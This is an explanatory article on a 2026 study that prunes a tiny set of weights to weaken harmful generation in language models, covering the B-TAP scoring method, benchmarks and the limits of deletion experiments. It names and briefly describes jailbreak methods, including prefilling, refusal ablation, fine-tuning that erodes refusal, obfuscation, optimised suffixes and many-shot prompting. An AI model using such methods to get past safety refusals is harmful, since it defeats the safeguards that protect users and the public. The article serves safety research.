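# Harmful generation in language models: the evidence from weight pruning for a small, shared set of weights

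## Harmful requests, refusals and the question about weights

A large language model is a program that writes text by repeatedly predicting the next word or part of a word. Developers train these models to be helpful but to decline some requests, such as those for working malware or instructions on hurting someone. People have found many ways around that training, and a model that has just declined a request will often answer it in full when someone uses one of them. The model must therefore have been able to write the harmful answer all along. Researchers want to know where in the model that ability is located and whether they could remove it without ruining the model's other abilities.

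One way to find out which weights an ability depends on is to delete some weights and see which abilities fail. In *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Content Using a Distinct, Unified Mechanism*, Orgad, Wei and colleagues (2026) set roughly 0.0005 percent of the weights in several models to zero. The models became much worse at writing harmful answers but kept most of their other skills.

### What a weight is

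A weight, or parameter, is one of the billions of numbers inside a model that training adjusts. Model names often include the number of weights, as in Llama-3.1-8B, which has about eight billion. The weights are arranged in rectangular grids called matrices, and nearly all of the model's computation is multiplying lists of numbers by these matrices.

The model first splits its input into tokens (words or pieces of words) and turns each token into a long list of numbers. In models of this size, the lists then pass through several dozen layers, each with an attention component and a multi-layer perceptron (MLP). Attention mixes information between positions in the text, so that the calculation at the word "it" can draw on the noun that "it" stands for. The MLP works on each position separately. In the models discussed here, attention has four matrices per layer and the MLP has three. After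 the last layer, the model converts its final list into a probability for every possible next token, picks a token, adds it to the text and starts again.

Researchers can't tell what a single weight does by looking at it, because its effect depends on all the others. They can prune it, which means setting it to zero. This removes one term from one sum and leaves the rest of the model unchanged. Engineers have mostly pruned models to make them smaller and cheaper to run, and may remove a large share of the weights. Orgad and colleagues prune to learn what the deleted weights were doing, and they delete very few. In an eight-billion-weight model, they remove 0.0005 percent, or about 40,000 weights, chosen individually from the attention and MLP matrices.

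### How a model learns to refuse

Training happens in stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict each next token in an enormous body of text. The training procedure adjusts the weights slightly to raise the probability of the true token. The resulting model is fluent and holds a great deal of knowledge, but it continues text and does not reliably follow instructions. It has also learned from any harmful material in the text.

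Developers then train the model further, usually by some combination of three methods:

- Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) shows the model example requests with good answers and trains it to imitate the answers.
- Direct preference optimisation (DPO) uses pairs of answers to the same request, one of which people or another model preferred, and makes the preferred answer more probable relative to the other.
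- Reinforcement learning (RL) has the model write its own answers, scores them, and makes high-scoring answers more likely.

Alignment training is the part of this later work that makes a model helpful and teaches it to refuse harmful requests. The word "Instruct" in a model's name means only that the developer trained it to follow instructions. For example, according to Orgad and colleagues, Mistral-7B-Instruct had instruction training but no explicit safety training, which makes it a useful comparison. OLMo-3-7B is also useful because its developers have released copies from successive stages, so outsiders can test the model before and after each kind of training.

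A model refuses when it declines a request, usually with a stock phrase such as "I'm sorry, but I can't help with that". To refuse well, it has to recognize harmful requests and produce the stock phrase, but it can still be able to write the answer. Harmful generation is the ability to produce a usable answer to a harmful request. A model may know the relevant facts but be unable to combine them into a usable answer. It may also agree to help and then write nonsense.

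### Why researchers call refusal brittle

Refusal works well against plain harmful requests but badly against people trying to defeat it. A jailbreak is any technique that gets an aligned model to answer a request it was trained to refuse. Orgad and colleagues test their models against eight classes of jailbreak.

Two of the eight methods for getting past refusal matter most for the argument. In prefilling, the model must continue an answer that has already begun to comply. In refusal ablation, the experimenters disable the model's ability to refuse so that they can measure what it generates without it. Two more methods train the model further. Adversarial fine-tuning uses a small number of harmful examples, and benign fine-tuning uses ordinary harmless data that happens to weaken refusal. The other four change only the prompt. Obfuscation disguises the wording of a request, optimised suffixes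 are found by a search procedure, translation puts the request into another language, and many-shot prompting exploits very long inputs.

Benign fine-tuning is perhaps the most telling of these, because nobody involved need intend any harm. After one pass of training on a general instruction dataset, the three main models in the study answered harmful requests that used no tricks, with average harmfulness scores of 0.30, 0.20 and 0.22 on a scale from 0 to 1. With many-shot prompting, the same models averaged 0.43, 0.29 and 0.24. A middling average can hide some thoroughly harmful answers. On requests with disguised text, the 14-billion-weight model averaged only 0.14, yet about a fifth of its responses scored above 0.3.

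Results like these have led many researchers to suspect that alignment training adds a thin layer of refusal and leaves the rest of the model mostly unchanged. If so, the model may have no internal representation of "harmful", only a collection of surface patterns that trigger a stock refusal. Jailbreaks can't settle this question, because they show that the ability to produce harmful content survives alignment training but not how the model organises it.

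### Measuring harm and usefulness

A pruning experiment needs harmful requests, a way to score the model's answers, and a check for unintended damage.

Orgad and colleagues take harmful requests from two public collections. They use AdvBench to find the weights, with 412 requests for choosing which weights to delete and another 100 for adjusting the settings. They measure the result mainly on 150 requests from HEx-PHI, covering five of its 11 categories of harm (malware, physical harm, privacy violation, adult content and hate speech). If they had tested only on the requests used to find the weights, they could not have told whether deleting those weights affected harmful answers more generally or just the answers to those requests.

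The researchers score each answer from 0 to 1 with StrongREJECT, an automatic classifier. A refusal or a harmless answer gets 0, and a fully compliant, specific, relevant harmful answer gets 1. The rating covers both how willing the answer is and how much usable content it has, so "Sure, here is how" followed by nothing of substance scores low. When the researchers tried an optimised suffix on the two Qwen models, the models complied but wrote off-topic answers about Marvel characters and fitness tips. Counting refusals alone would have made the attack look successful, but the StrongREJECT scores were 0.049 and 0.026.

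A low StrongREJECT score is ambiguous, because a model can score near zero by refusing, wandering off the subject or producing gibberish. In several of the published sample outputs, the pruned model repeats a single character. The authors therefore count refusals separately, by looking for stock phrases, and have another language model, Cohere's Command A, rate how coherent the output is. A fall in the StrongREJECT score needs to be read alongside those two measures.

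Utility is performance on benign benchmarks, and here the suite is broad:

| Ability | Benchmarks |
|---|---|
| Factual recall | TriviaQA (1,000 sampled questions) |
| Everyday reasoning | BoolQ, RTE, HellaSwag, WinoGrande, ARC-Challenge, OpenBookQA |
| Knowledge | MMLU, MMLU-Pro, GPQA, TruthfulQA |
| Mathematics | GSM8K, MATH |
| Following instructions | IFEval |
| Writing code | HumanEval, MBPP |
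| Open-ended helpfulness | 1,000 instructions from Alpaca, rated by Command A |

Most of these tests have right answers that a program can check, so they are easy to run and repeat. They are less good at detecting narrow damage. A model that had become useless on legitimate questions about poisons, for example, could still score just as well on every test in the table. This is a real concern here because, in the authors' own experiments, pruned models refused harmless questions about personal finance more often.

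### Three possible answers

Suppose someone has got past the refusal and the model is now writing a harmful answer. Which weights does it depend on?

A language model may generate harmful content with the same weights it uses for everything else. There is a good case for this, because instructions for breaking into a computer look a lot like instructions for repairing one, with numbered steps, technical vocabulary and code that has to run. If the weights are the same, nobody can delete the ability to generate harmful content without damaging other abilities. A model that could no longer write malware, for example, could hardly write code. Each batch of deleted weights should then reduce benign performance about as much as it reduces harm, and a plot of utility against harmfulness should be close to a straight line.

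Alternatively, each kind of harm might have its own weights. Writing malware takes programming knowledge and writing hate speech takes knowledge of stereotypes, so there is no obvious reason for the two to share weights. On this hypothesis, deleting the weights that matter for malware would leave the model's hate speech as fluent as before and its benign abilities intact. The sets of weights identified using different kinds of harmful request should barely overlap. Anyone who wanted to remove harmful generation altogether would have to work through each category separately, and would miss any they had not thought of.

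Orgad and colleagues defend the hypothesis that harmful answers of all kinds need a small common set of weights that benign answers mostly do not. Its prediction is the boldest of the three. If researchers choose weights using malware requests alone and delete them, the model should also get much worse at producing hate speech and instructions for physical harm, while its scores on benign benchmarks hold steady. The sets of weights found for different kinds of harm should also overlap well beyond chance. This hypothesis is the least expected of the three on its face, because malware and hate speech are alike mainly in that people disapprove of both. Orgad and colleagues suspect that they share weights because alignment training teaches the model the same refusal for every kind of harmful request.

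These predictions all concern a model that is not refusing. A model that refuses scores zero for harmfulness even if its weights could produce harmful text, so a deletion that only made it refuse more would appear to have removed that ability. The experiments therefore use jailbreaks to get past refusal and measure what the model can still produce.

The truth may not match any one hypothesis exactly. Two kinds of harm might share most of their weights while a third uses mostly different ones, or deleting weights might spare arithmetic but damage instruction-following. The experiments produce percentages, and it is partly a matter of judgement how large a percentage must be to justify the word "shared" or "separable".

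### The study and its versions

Hadas Orgad, the first author, is a research fellow at Harvard's Kempner Institute. Her co-authors are Boyi Wei and Peter Henderson at Princeton, Kaden Zheng and Martin Wattenberg at Harvard, Seraphina Goldfarb-Tarrant at Cohere, and Yonatan Belinkov at the Technion and the Kempner Institute. Wei and Henderson used pruning in 2024 to study the weights involved in refusal. The new method adapts that earlier work and scores each weight by its estimated effect on a harmful answer.

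The main experiments use three aligned models, Meta's Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Alibaba's Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct. The authors also use Mistral-7B-Instruct and the OLMo-3-7B family to compare stages of training. Pruning requires access to a model's weights, and the weights of all these models are openly available. The models are small and dated by the standards of late 2026. The authors acknowledge that any practical use would require work on larger models, and they present pruning as a way of studying models, not as a defence ready for deployment. They have published their code and data.

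The study first appeared as a preprint in April 2026, and its title has changed more than once. ICLR, a machine-learning conference held in Rio de Janeiro that month, lists it as *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Content Using a Unified Mechanism*. ICML, held in Seoul in July, lists it under the preprint's title, *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Content Using a Distinct, Unified Mechanism*. Both conferences have a main programme and many workshops. The call for papers for one ICLR workshop, *Principled Design for Trustworthy AI* (2026), limited papers to nine pages before appendices and classed them as non-archival. The title and abstract in a conference listing do not establish whether the main programme or a workshop accepted the study, so its presence at ICLR and ICML does not prove that it passed full main-conference review.

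By June the authors were wording their claims more carefully. In an invited online talk on 19 June, *LLMs Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism, Shared Across Harm Types*, Orgad (2026) dropped the word "unified". The April abstract had described the weights as "general across harm types and distinct from benign capabilities". The June abstract says that the mechanism is "at least partially separable" from the one behind benign abilities, and that pruning weights found with one kind of harm "often" reduces the others. The revised preprint, finished by August, also used "Distinct Mechanism, Shared Across Harm Types" in its title.

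The new wording, "shared", is easier to defend than "unified", which suggests that a single mechanism produces every harmful answer. "Shared" requires only that different harms depend on some of the same weights, and deleting weights can test that directly. The revision also made one change of substance. The authors no longer attribute emergent misalignment, the broad misbehaviour that can follow fine-tuning on a narrow set of bad examples, to the same weights that support harmful answers.

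## How harmful-generation weights are found and removed

In *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism*, a revised preprint, Orgad, Wei and colleagues (2026) find and remove the weights behind harmful answers with a method called Behavior-Targeted Attribution and Pruning (B-TAP). B-TAP estimates the effect of deleting each weight, for all weights at once. Measuring these effects directly would mean zeroing, testing and restoring one weight at a time, which would take eight billion rounds in an eight-billion-weight model. B-TAP scores each weight on a set of harmful answers and on a set of benign ones, then zeroes the weights that matter a lot for the harmful answers and comparatively little for the benign ones.

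### The importance score

Take a harmful request and a harmful answer to it. The model assigns a probability to each token of the answer, given the request and the tokens before it. Multiplying these together gives the probability of the whole answer, and the loss is the negative logarithm of that probability:

L = −log p(response | request)

A loss of zero would mean that the model was certain to write exactly this answer. The loss rises as the answer becomes less probable.

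Developers minimise the same kind of loss in training, so standard software can already calculate its gradient. The gradient for a weight, written ∂L/∂W, is the rate at which the loss rises as that weight increases. One run forward through the model and one run backward yield the gradients for all the weights together. B-TAP multiplies each gradient by the weight's current value:

I = W × ∂L/∂W

This product estimates how deleting a weight would change the loss. If a weight changes by a small amount δ, the loss changes by about δ × ∂L/∂W. This first-order Taylor approximation uses the slope of the loss and ignores how that slope changes. Deleting a weight means changing it by −W, so the loss changes by about −W × ∂L/∂W, which is the importance score I with its sign reversed.

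Suppose a weight has the value 0.5 and its gradient is −0.2. Its score is −0.1, so zeroing it should raise the loss on the harmful answer by about 0.1. That would make the answer roughly 10 percent less probable, since e to the power −0.1 is about 0.90. The weight supports the harmful answer and is a candidate for deletion. With a gradient of +0.2 the score would be +0.1, which would mean that the weight was holding the answer back. B-TAP leaves weights with positive scores alone. (A single weight in a real model usually has a far smaller effect than this.)

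Scores from one answer would be noisy and might reflect its topic, so Orgad and colleagues average over 412 answers. A weight that helps with half the answers and hinders the other half gets an average score near zero and is not removed. Averaging over a mixture of harms therefore favours weights that contribute to many kinds of harmful answer, so finding shared weights this way would be weak evidence that different kinds of harm depend on the same weights. To test whether they do, the researchers have to compute the scores from one kind of harm at a time.

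### Where the criterion came from

Researchers have been estimating the effect of deleting weights since at least 1989, when LeCun, Denker and Solla published *Optimal Brain Damage*. To make networks smaller, they looked for weights whose removal would barely raise the training loss. Once training has settled, the average gradient on the training data is close to zero, so a first-order score is close to zero for every weight, including the important ones. They therefore used the next term of the Taylor series, which is half the curvature of the loss multiplied by the square of the weight.

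Thirty years later, Lee, Ajanthan and Torr (2019) returned to gradients in *SNIP*. They pruned networks before training, when the gradients are still large, and ranked connections by the absolute value of weight times gradient. Sun, Liu and colleagues (2024) used no gradients in *A Simple and Effective Pruning Approach for Large Language Models*. Their method, Wanda, scores each weight by multiplying its size by the size of the signals that reach it. This needs only a forward pass, which takes little enough computation to be practical for large models.

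These methods all serve compression, so their users delete the weights with the lowest scores. Pochinkov and Schoots (2024), in *Dissecting Language Models*, instead tried to make a model lose a chosen ability by removing whole neurons that mattered more for that ability than for general performance. Wei, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Assessing the Brittleness of Safety Alignment via Pruning and Low-Rank Modifications*, worked with individual weights in two Llama-2 chat models. Using both SNIP and Wanda, they scored each weight once on safety data and once on general data, then isolated the weights that ranked high only for safety, about 3 percent of the model.

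B-TAP takes the SNIP score and the two-dataset comparison from Wei and colleagues. Orgad and colleagues apply them to harmful answers and keep the sign of the score, which SNIP discards. In a February talk, Orgad (2026) said that keeping the sign had proved very important for finding weights specific to harmful content. She also compared the score to those used in circuit analysis, where researchers trace a behaviour through a model's internal signals. Circuit methods usually require researchers to choose a token position and a substitute signal to insert there. Deleting a weight requires neither choice, and the pruned model can run on any input.

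### Sparing the weights that benign text needs

Many of the weights that support a harmful answer also support grammar, lists and staying on the subject, so deleting every high-scoring weight would wreck the model. B-TAP therefore needs two calibration sets, which are collections of text used only to compute scores.

For the harmful set, Orgad and colleagues pair 412 AdvBench requests with answers from a copy of the model under study that has its refusals disabled. For pretrained models, they supply the first ten tokens of the matching instruction-tuned model's answer, and the pretrained model continues from there. The benign set, which they call the preservation set, has 412 examples from Alpaca, a public collection of instructions with answers, with safety-related prompts filtered out. In preliminary tests, 412 examples worked better than 128, and larger samples brought no meaningful improvement.

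Both sets go into the model as raw text, without the markup that normally separates a user's turn from the model's. This worked substantially better than including the markup. The authors suspect that the markup shifted the scoring towards weights that process the markup.

The two sets differ in source as well as harmfulness, since the model wrote the harmful answers while the benign ones come from Alpaca. A weight that served the model's habits of phrasing, on any subject, could therefore score high on the harmful set and low on the benign one. Weights found from the model's own trivia answers hardly overlap with those found from harmful answers, which eases this concern somewhat, though trivia answers tend to be short. Removing safety-related prompts from Alpaca also leaves few harmless questions on touchy subjects, so little in the benign set leads B-TAP to protect the weights needed to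 answer them.

B-TAP uses both sets of scores to choose which weights to delete. The top-q set contains the fraction q of weights that most strongly support the harmful answers, and the top-p set contains the fraction p that matter most for the benign examples. B-TAP deletes every weight that is in the top-q set but not in the top-p set.

Here is an invented model with ten weights, where q and p are both 40 percent, so that each set has four members:

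| Weight | Value | Gradient on harmful answers | Signed harmful score | Unsigned benign score | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | −0.20 | −0.100 | 0.01 | Deleted |
| 2 | −0.40 | 0.30 | −0.120 | 0.15 | Spared: benign text needs it |
| 3 | 0.80 | 0.25 | +0.200 | 0.02 | Kept: holds harmful answers back |
| 4 | 0.10 | −0.60 | −0.060 | 0.02 | Deleted |
| 5 | −0.30 | −0.10 | +0.030 | 0.03 | Kept |
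| 6 | −0.30 | 0.30 | −0.090 | 0.08 | Spared: benign text needs it |
| 7 | 0.60 | −0.05 | −0.030 | 0.12 | Kept |
| 8 | 0.90 | 0.01 | +0.009 | 0.09 | Kept |
| 9 | −0.70 | 0.02 | −0.014 | 0.04 | Kept |
| 10 | 0.05 | −0.20 | −0.010 | 0.01 | Kept |

Weights 2, 1, 6 and 4 have the most negative harmful scores, and weights 2, 7, 8 and 6 have the largest benign scores. Subtracting the second list from the first leaves weights 1 and 4, which are deleted. A weight's size doesn't reliably indicate how much it affects harmful answers. Weight 8 is the largest in the table but hardly affects them, and weight 4 is deleted even though it is one of the smallest.

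If the harmful scores had no signs, the top four would be weights 3, 2, 1 and 6, and after the subtraction B-TAP would delete 3 and 1. Weight 3 suppresses the harmful answers more strongly than weight 1 supports them, so by the first-order estimate, deleting both would lower the loss by 0.1 and make the harmful answers more likely. With signs, B-TAP deletes weights 1 and 4, which raises the estimated loss by 0.16.

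The signs are a hindrance for the benign set, where the aim is to protect any weight with a large influence. Orgad and colleagues regard the direction of that influence as noisy and hard to interpret. Signed scores also run into the problem that LeCun, Denker and Solla faced. Because a trained model is already good at ordinary text, the gradients from different benign examples tend to point in different directions and cancel. A weight that scores +0.3 on one example and −0.3 on the next has a signed average of zero, even though deleting it could disturb both answers. Wei and colleagues take the absolute value for each example before averaging, which gives this weight a score of 0.3. The new study reports that, of the combinations tested, signed scores for deletion and unsigned scores for protection gave the best trade-off.

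### How many weights, and from where

The fractions that Orgad and colleagues settled on are tiny. The counts below are those fractions multiplied by each model's nominal size:

| Model | q | p | Candidates for deletion | Protected weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 0.004% | 0.07% | about 320,000 | about 5.6 million |
| Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct | 0.001% | 0.01% | about 140,000 | about 1.4 million |
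| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | 0.0007% | 0.007% | about 224,000 | about 2.2 million |

The reported range of 0.0005 to 0.001 percent refers to the weights deleted, which is 40,000 to 80,000 weights in an eight-billion-weight model. For Llama, q, the share of weights selected as candidates before the subtraction, is 0.004 percent. The number of candidates left after the subtraction is not reported for each model, but if the range holds for Llama, only between an eighth and a quarter remain.

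That overlap would be far larger than chance. Protecting a random 0.07 percent of the weights would spare about 0.07 percent of the candidates from removal, whereas here it would have spared at least three quarters. Most of the weights that contribute most to harmful answers in Llama would then also be among the most important for ordinary instructions. The claim that harmful generation has separate weights concerns the weights that remain after these shared ones are excluded. The authors acknowledge that the full mechanism must include general language-modelling components, and write that B-TAP finds a compact part of it.

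How the weights are grouped for ranking is less clear. A ranking can cover every weight in the model, or each matrix can have its own quota. Wei and colleagues rank within each row of each matrix. B-TAP cannot use that method unchanged, because a row of about 4,000 weights would contribute 0.16 of a weight at Llama's value of q. Orgad and colleagues define their sets as top fractions but do not specify in the paper what they are fractions of.

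Orgad said in a February talk that pruning removes a few weights from every matrix, usually 100 or fewer. A 4,096 by 4,096 matrix has nearly 17 million weights, so a quota of 0.004 percent would make about 670 of them candidates for removal. If an eighth to a quarter of those were removed, the matrix would lose about 80 to 170 weights. This is reasonably consistent with ranking weights separately within each matrix, but a global ranking could give similar averages, and her remark was impromptu and described work still in progress.

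If weights are ranked across the whole model, finding deleted weights scattered through every layer would be evidence that the model spreads harmful generation widely. It would be weaker evidence if each matrix has its own quota, because the quota would itself cause most of the scatter.

### Setting the two cut-offs

Raising q marks more weights for deletion, and raising p protects more of them. Orgad and colleagues try many pairs of values and test each pair on their 100 validation requests from AdvBench. Among the pairs that bring the average StrongREJECT score below 0.1, they choose the one with the highest accuracy on TriviaQA. If no pair does, they choose the one with the lowest StrongREJECT score among those that reduce the model's TriviaQA accuracy by no more than a tenth, such as from 50 percent to 45.

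With 1,000 questions and accuracy near 68 percent, chance alone moves a TriviaQA score by about 1.5 percentage points either way. Because the search picks the best of many pairs, the winner is likely to be partly lucky, and its TriviaQA score will look slightly better than it should. The harmfulness score on the 100 validation requests has the same problem, which is one reason to measure the main results on HEx-PHI. The trade-off curves comparing aligned and unaligned models use TriviaQA and the AdvBench validation requests, so this bias can still affect them.

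I would worry more about what TriviaQA leaves out.

Because its answers are short facts, the search could still select a pair of cut-offs that damaged the model's ability to write long explanations or follow detailed instructions. The finished models lose the most on instruction-following, which was not used in the selection.

Reaching the target of 0.1 also required a larger reduction in some models than in others. With prefilling, the unpruned Llama model scored 0.58 on the validation requests and Qwen2.5-14B scored only 0.17, so Llama's score had to fall by more than four fifths and Qwen's by less than half. The authors give another reason not to read much into differences between models: better settings than the chosen ones may exist. They wanted to show that a good separation exists, not to reduce harmfulness as far as possible. A search is legitimate for that purpose, provided the chosen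 setting also works on other requests and benchmarks.

The researchers use the same p and q when they target other abilities, such as explaining why a request is harmful. A separate search found slightly better values for some abilities, but keeping the values the same prevents differences in the number of deleted weights from confounding the comparison.

### From one weight to thousands

Each importance score estimates the effect of deleting one weight while all the others stay in place. B-TAP then deletes tens of thousands together. Adding up the scores would give the right answer only if the weights did not interact, and the next term in the Taylor series shows what the sum omits:

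change in L ≈ −Σ Iᵢ + ½ Σ Σ WᵢWⱼHᵢⱼ

The first sum runs over the deleted weights and the double sum over all pairs of them. Hᵢⱼ measures how much the gradient for weight i changes as weight j changes. 40,000 deleted weights form about 800 million pairs.

Because weights interact, their individual scores can add up to more or less than the effect of deleting them together. Suppose a signal passes through two weights in a row, both equal to 1, and contributes 1 to the output. Deleting either weight removes the whole contribution, so each weight scores 1, for a total of 2, but deleting both removes only 1. The total can also be too low. If either of two weights is enough to switch on a later part of the model, deleting one changes almost nothing, so both scores are close to zero, but deleting both switches that part off.

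Backups of this second kind are the more serious problem for B-TAP. It can miss weights that support harmful answers in parallel, which would make the selected set incomplete. It can also fail to protect benign abilities that rely on several interchangeable weights, and benchmarks would reveal any resulting damage only if they tested those abilities.

The estimate for a single weight extends the slope at the weight's current value in a straight line to zero. If that line were accurate, halving a weight would have half the effect of deleting it, and reversing its sign would have twice the effect. Someone in the February audience suggested reversing the signs, which Orgad had not tried. She had tried multiplying the weights by numbers between 0 and 1 and saw nothing interesting. She thinks zero is special because it stops information from flowing through the connection. Zero would not be special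 if the effect were purely linear, but her remark is too brief to establish how inaccurate the straight line is.

Better estimates are possible in principle. *Optimal Brain Surgeon* (Hassibi, Stork and Wolff, 1993) used the full table of interactions between weights, but for eight billion weights that table would have 64 billion billion entries. A remedy that needs less computation would be to delete a small batch of weights, recompute the scores and repeat, but B-TAP computes its scores only once.

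The experiments do not depend on the estimates being accurate. Orgad and colleagues use the scores only to choose which weights to delete, then measure what the model can still do. If the ranking were bad, deleting those weights would reduce harmfulness only slightly or greatly damage other abilities. The ranking does seem to be informative, since deleting the next-ranked weights reduces harmfulness less than deleting the top-ranked ones.

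## What removing weights can and cannot prove

Even if deleting some weights ruins a model's harmful answers, this doesn't prove that the model's ability to write them was stored in those weights. Orgad and colleagues compare B-TAP to lesion studies, in which neuroscientists infer what a part of the brain does from what patients lose when it is damaged. The same caution applies to those studies.

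### The terms

Suppose an invented model has 1,000 weights in ten equal layers and can write recipes and poems. Call five of those weights S.

- S is *necessary* for recipes if the model can't write them without S. In practice this is a matter of degree, since the model's recipe score might fall from 0.8 to 0.1 and not to zero.
- S is *sufficient* for recipes if the model can still write them after someone deletes the other 995 weights.
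- S is *specific* to recipes if deleting it ruins them and leaves the model's other abilities as they were. Nobody can test every ability, so a claim of specificity only covers the abilities that somebody tested.
- S is *sparse* because it contains a small share of the weights, here 0.5 percent.
- S is *localised in layers* if its effect comes from a few neighbouring layers. Five weights in layer 4 would be both sparse and localised. Five weights spread over layers 1, 3, 5, 7 and 9 would be sparse only, and the whole of layer 4 would be localised but hardly sparse.
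- Deleting S produces a *single dissociation* if recipes suffer and poems don't. The dissociation is *double* if deleting some other set, T, ruins poems and spares recipes.

Orgad and colleagues set a numerical threshold for localisation before looking at the results. They delete only the selected weights within a run of adjacent layers. They count the effect as localised if a run of at most a quarter of the layers gives a StrongREJECT score within 0.05 of the score from deleting all the selected weights.

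### Why one dissociation is not enough

In 1953 the surgeon William Scoville removed part of each temporal lobe from H.M., a man with severe epilepsy. Scoville and Brenda Milner reported in *Loss of Recent Memory after Bilateral Hippocampal Lesions* (1957) that H.M. could no longer form lasting memories of new events, although his intelligence was normal and he could still repeat a short list of digits.

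This is a single dissociation, and it might arise simply because forming lasting memories is harder than repeating digits, so that any serious damage would affect it first. But difficulty alone can't also explain the opposite problem, which Warrington and Shallice described in *The Selective Impairment of Auditory Verbal Short-Term Memory* (1969). Their patient struggled to repeat more than a digit or two, but he could learn and retain new material.

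The same worry applies to language models. A model has to write a specific, on-topic answer to score well on StrongREJECT, but only has to pick the most likely of four endings to score well on HellaSwag, one of the benign benchmarks. If pruning made a model slightly worse at everything, the decline might therefore appear first in its harmful answers. The double dissociation that Orgad and colleagues report between harmful generation and refusal helps address this worry.

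Even a double dissociation doesn't prove that a system has two separate modules. David Plaut made this objection in *Double Dissociation without Modularity* (1995), using a neural network that pronounced written words by way of their meanings. Some damage hurt abstract words more than concrete ones and other damage did the reverse, although the network had no separate component for either.

A single mechanism can produce a double dissociation between refusing and answering. Suppose a model computes one number for each request, refuses if the number is high and answers if it is low. Some weights raise the number and others lower it. Deleting the first group impairs refusing and spares answering, and deleting the second does the opposite. To rule out this explanation, experimenters have to measure harmful answers after disabling refusal.

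### The argument, premise by premise

The inference from pruning has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Deleting set S reduces behaviour B.
2. Deleting comparable sets does not reduce B, or reduces it much less.
3. Other abilities survive the deletion of S.
4. Therefore S supports B specifically.

Testing the first premise requires harmfulness scores from a model that isn't refusing. Llama refused 85 percent of plain harmful requests before pruning and 99 percent after, so its scores on those requests are of little use for this test.

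The second premise depends on what counts as a comparable set of weights. A random set of the same size is a weak control, because most individual weights in a large model hardly matter. Orgad and colleagues strengthen this control by matching the number of weights deleted from each matrix and the distribution of their magnitudes. They also test deleting the weights that rank just below the selected ones. Neither control reproduces the full effect.

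Neither control necessarily does the same amount of general damage as deleting the harmful-generation weights, though. Perplexity, one measure of this damage, is e raised to the average loss per token. A perplexity of 7 means the model is about as uncertain as if it were choosing between seven equally likely tokens. Deleting the harmful-generation weights raises perplexity on ordinary text from 6.8 to 7.1 in Llama and from 5.2 to 5.6 in Qwen2.5-14B. Random deletion leaves the models almost unchanged, so a sceptic could say that harmful answers are fragile and that any deletion that did as much damage as the targeted one would ruin them.

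Another of the study's experiments answers the sceptic, since models with considerable general damage evidently still write harmful answers. To disable refusal, Orgad and colleagues also tried the earlier method of Wei and colleagues, which deletes about 2,600 times as many weights as their own method does. Perplexity rose to 8.0 in Llama and 6.7 in Qwen2.5-14B, well above the levels after B-TAP. Yet these models scored 0.78 and 0.64 for harmfulness, higher than the intact models scored even with prefilling.

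### Super weights and the third premise

The first two premises can both be true of weights that aren't specific to the behaviour. Yu, Wang and colleagues (2024) found in *The Super Weight in Large Language Models* that deleting a single weight can raise a model's perplexity about a thousandfold. According to Apple's summary of the research, *The Super Weight*, Llama-7B has one such weight and can't produce meaningful text without it. Deleting thousands of other unusually large weights, including some larger than the super weight, makes the model only slightly worse.

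The super weight sits early in the network and creates a very large signal that persists through the later layers. Without this signal, stopwords (common words such as "the") become far more probable and words with content become less probable.

If someone deleted a super weight and tested only harmful answers, those answers would disappear, while deleting comparable weights would have little effect. The super weight is sparse, localised and necessary for harmful generation, but it is also necessary for generating everything else, including recipes and poems. Only the third premise, that other abilities survive the deletion, separates super weights from what Orgad and colleagues claim to have found. B-TAP's set of protected weights is meant to prevent super weights from being deleted.

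The choice of benchmarks therefore matters. Subramanian, Akinfaderin and Sehwag (2026), in *Super Weights in LLMs and the Failure of Selective Training*, deleted the published super weights of OLMo-7B, and its perplexity rose from 9.59 to 42,024. Its accuracy on ARC-Easy, a multiple-choice science test, fell only from 73.3 to 60.5 percent, when guessing would give about 25 percent. A model answers a question on such a test correctly if it gives the correct option a higher probability than the other three, and it may still do this when it can no longer write a sentence.

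Several of the benign benchmarks that Orgad and colleagues use are multiple choice, so good scores on them are weak evidence that a pruned model can still write. Scores on mathematics, code and open-ended instructions are better evidence, because the model has to produce the answer itself.

A large weight is also not necessarily a super weight. Subramanian and colleagues confirmed the collapse in all five models where they removed weights at published locations. In five other models, they chose weights by size alone, and removing them had no measurable effect.

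### What the conclusion leaves open

Even if all three premises hold, "S supports B" can mean several things. S might compose harmful answers, or it might connect other parts of the model that compose them. The neurologist Norman Geschwind, whom Orgad and colleagues also cite, argued in *Disconnexion Syndromes in Animals and Man* (1965) that patients can lose an ability when damage cuts the connections between brain areas, even if the areas are intact. This reading suits a pruning experiment because every weight is a connection. Finally, S might normally suppress a competing behaviour, such as refusal, which takes over once S is removed.

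Orgad and colleagues claim that the selected weights, S, are necessary for harmful generation, but not that they are sufficient, because a model that keeps only S collapses. That was to be expected, since no tiny fraction of a language model's weights could form a sentence alone. It would be more informative to test whether S is sufficient given the rest of the model. An experimenter could delete a larger set that includes S, check that the model no longer gives harmful answers, and then restore only S. If the harmful answers came back, S would be enough to complete an otherwise working mechanism.

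The selected weights also appear to be only partly necessary. With refusal disabled and an answer already begun, deleting them lowered Llama's score from 0.67 to 0.35 in one set of runs, so the model could evidently still write some harmful answers without them. The claim of necessity also applies only to the model without further training, because a little fine-tuning on harmful examples largely restores the ability.

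### Other parts may compensate

Whole layers can compensate for each other, just as single weights can, so a deletion experiment may understate how much a component contributes. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) studied this in a seven-billion-weight model from Google DeepMind's Chinchilla family. They gave it prompts that ended just before a fact, such as the sport a named athlete played. They then replaced one attention layer's output with its output from other prompts, and measured how strongly every layer pushed towards the model's original answer.

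In their examples, a later attention layer contributed more to the top answer once an earlier one was removed. Some of the later MLP layers, which normally lower the top answer's score, also lowered it less. These changes only partly compensated for the removal. The researchers had expected that removing a layer would reduce the answer's score by at least as much as the layer directly contributed, since the removal could also disrupt later layers. For most prompts and layers, the reduction was smaller.

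Compensation can't explain a large fall in harmful answers, because backups would have made that fall smaller. It is a bigger problem for the second and third premises. A comparable set may look unimportant only because other parts of the model compensate when it is removed. Benign abilities may also have used S but survived its removal because they had backups, while harmful generation had none. S would then be hard to replace when the model writes harmful answers, but not specific to them. This difference hardly matters to someone who only wants to remove harmful generation, but it matters a lot for the claim that harmful answers have a distinct mechanism.

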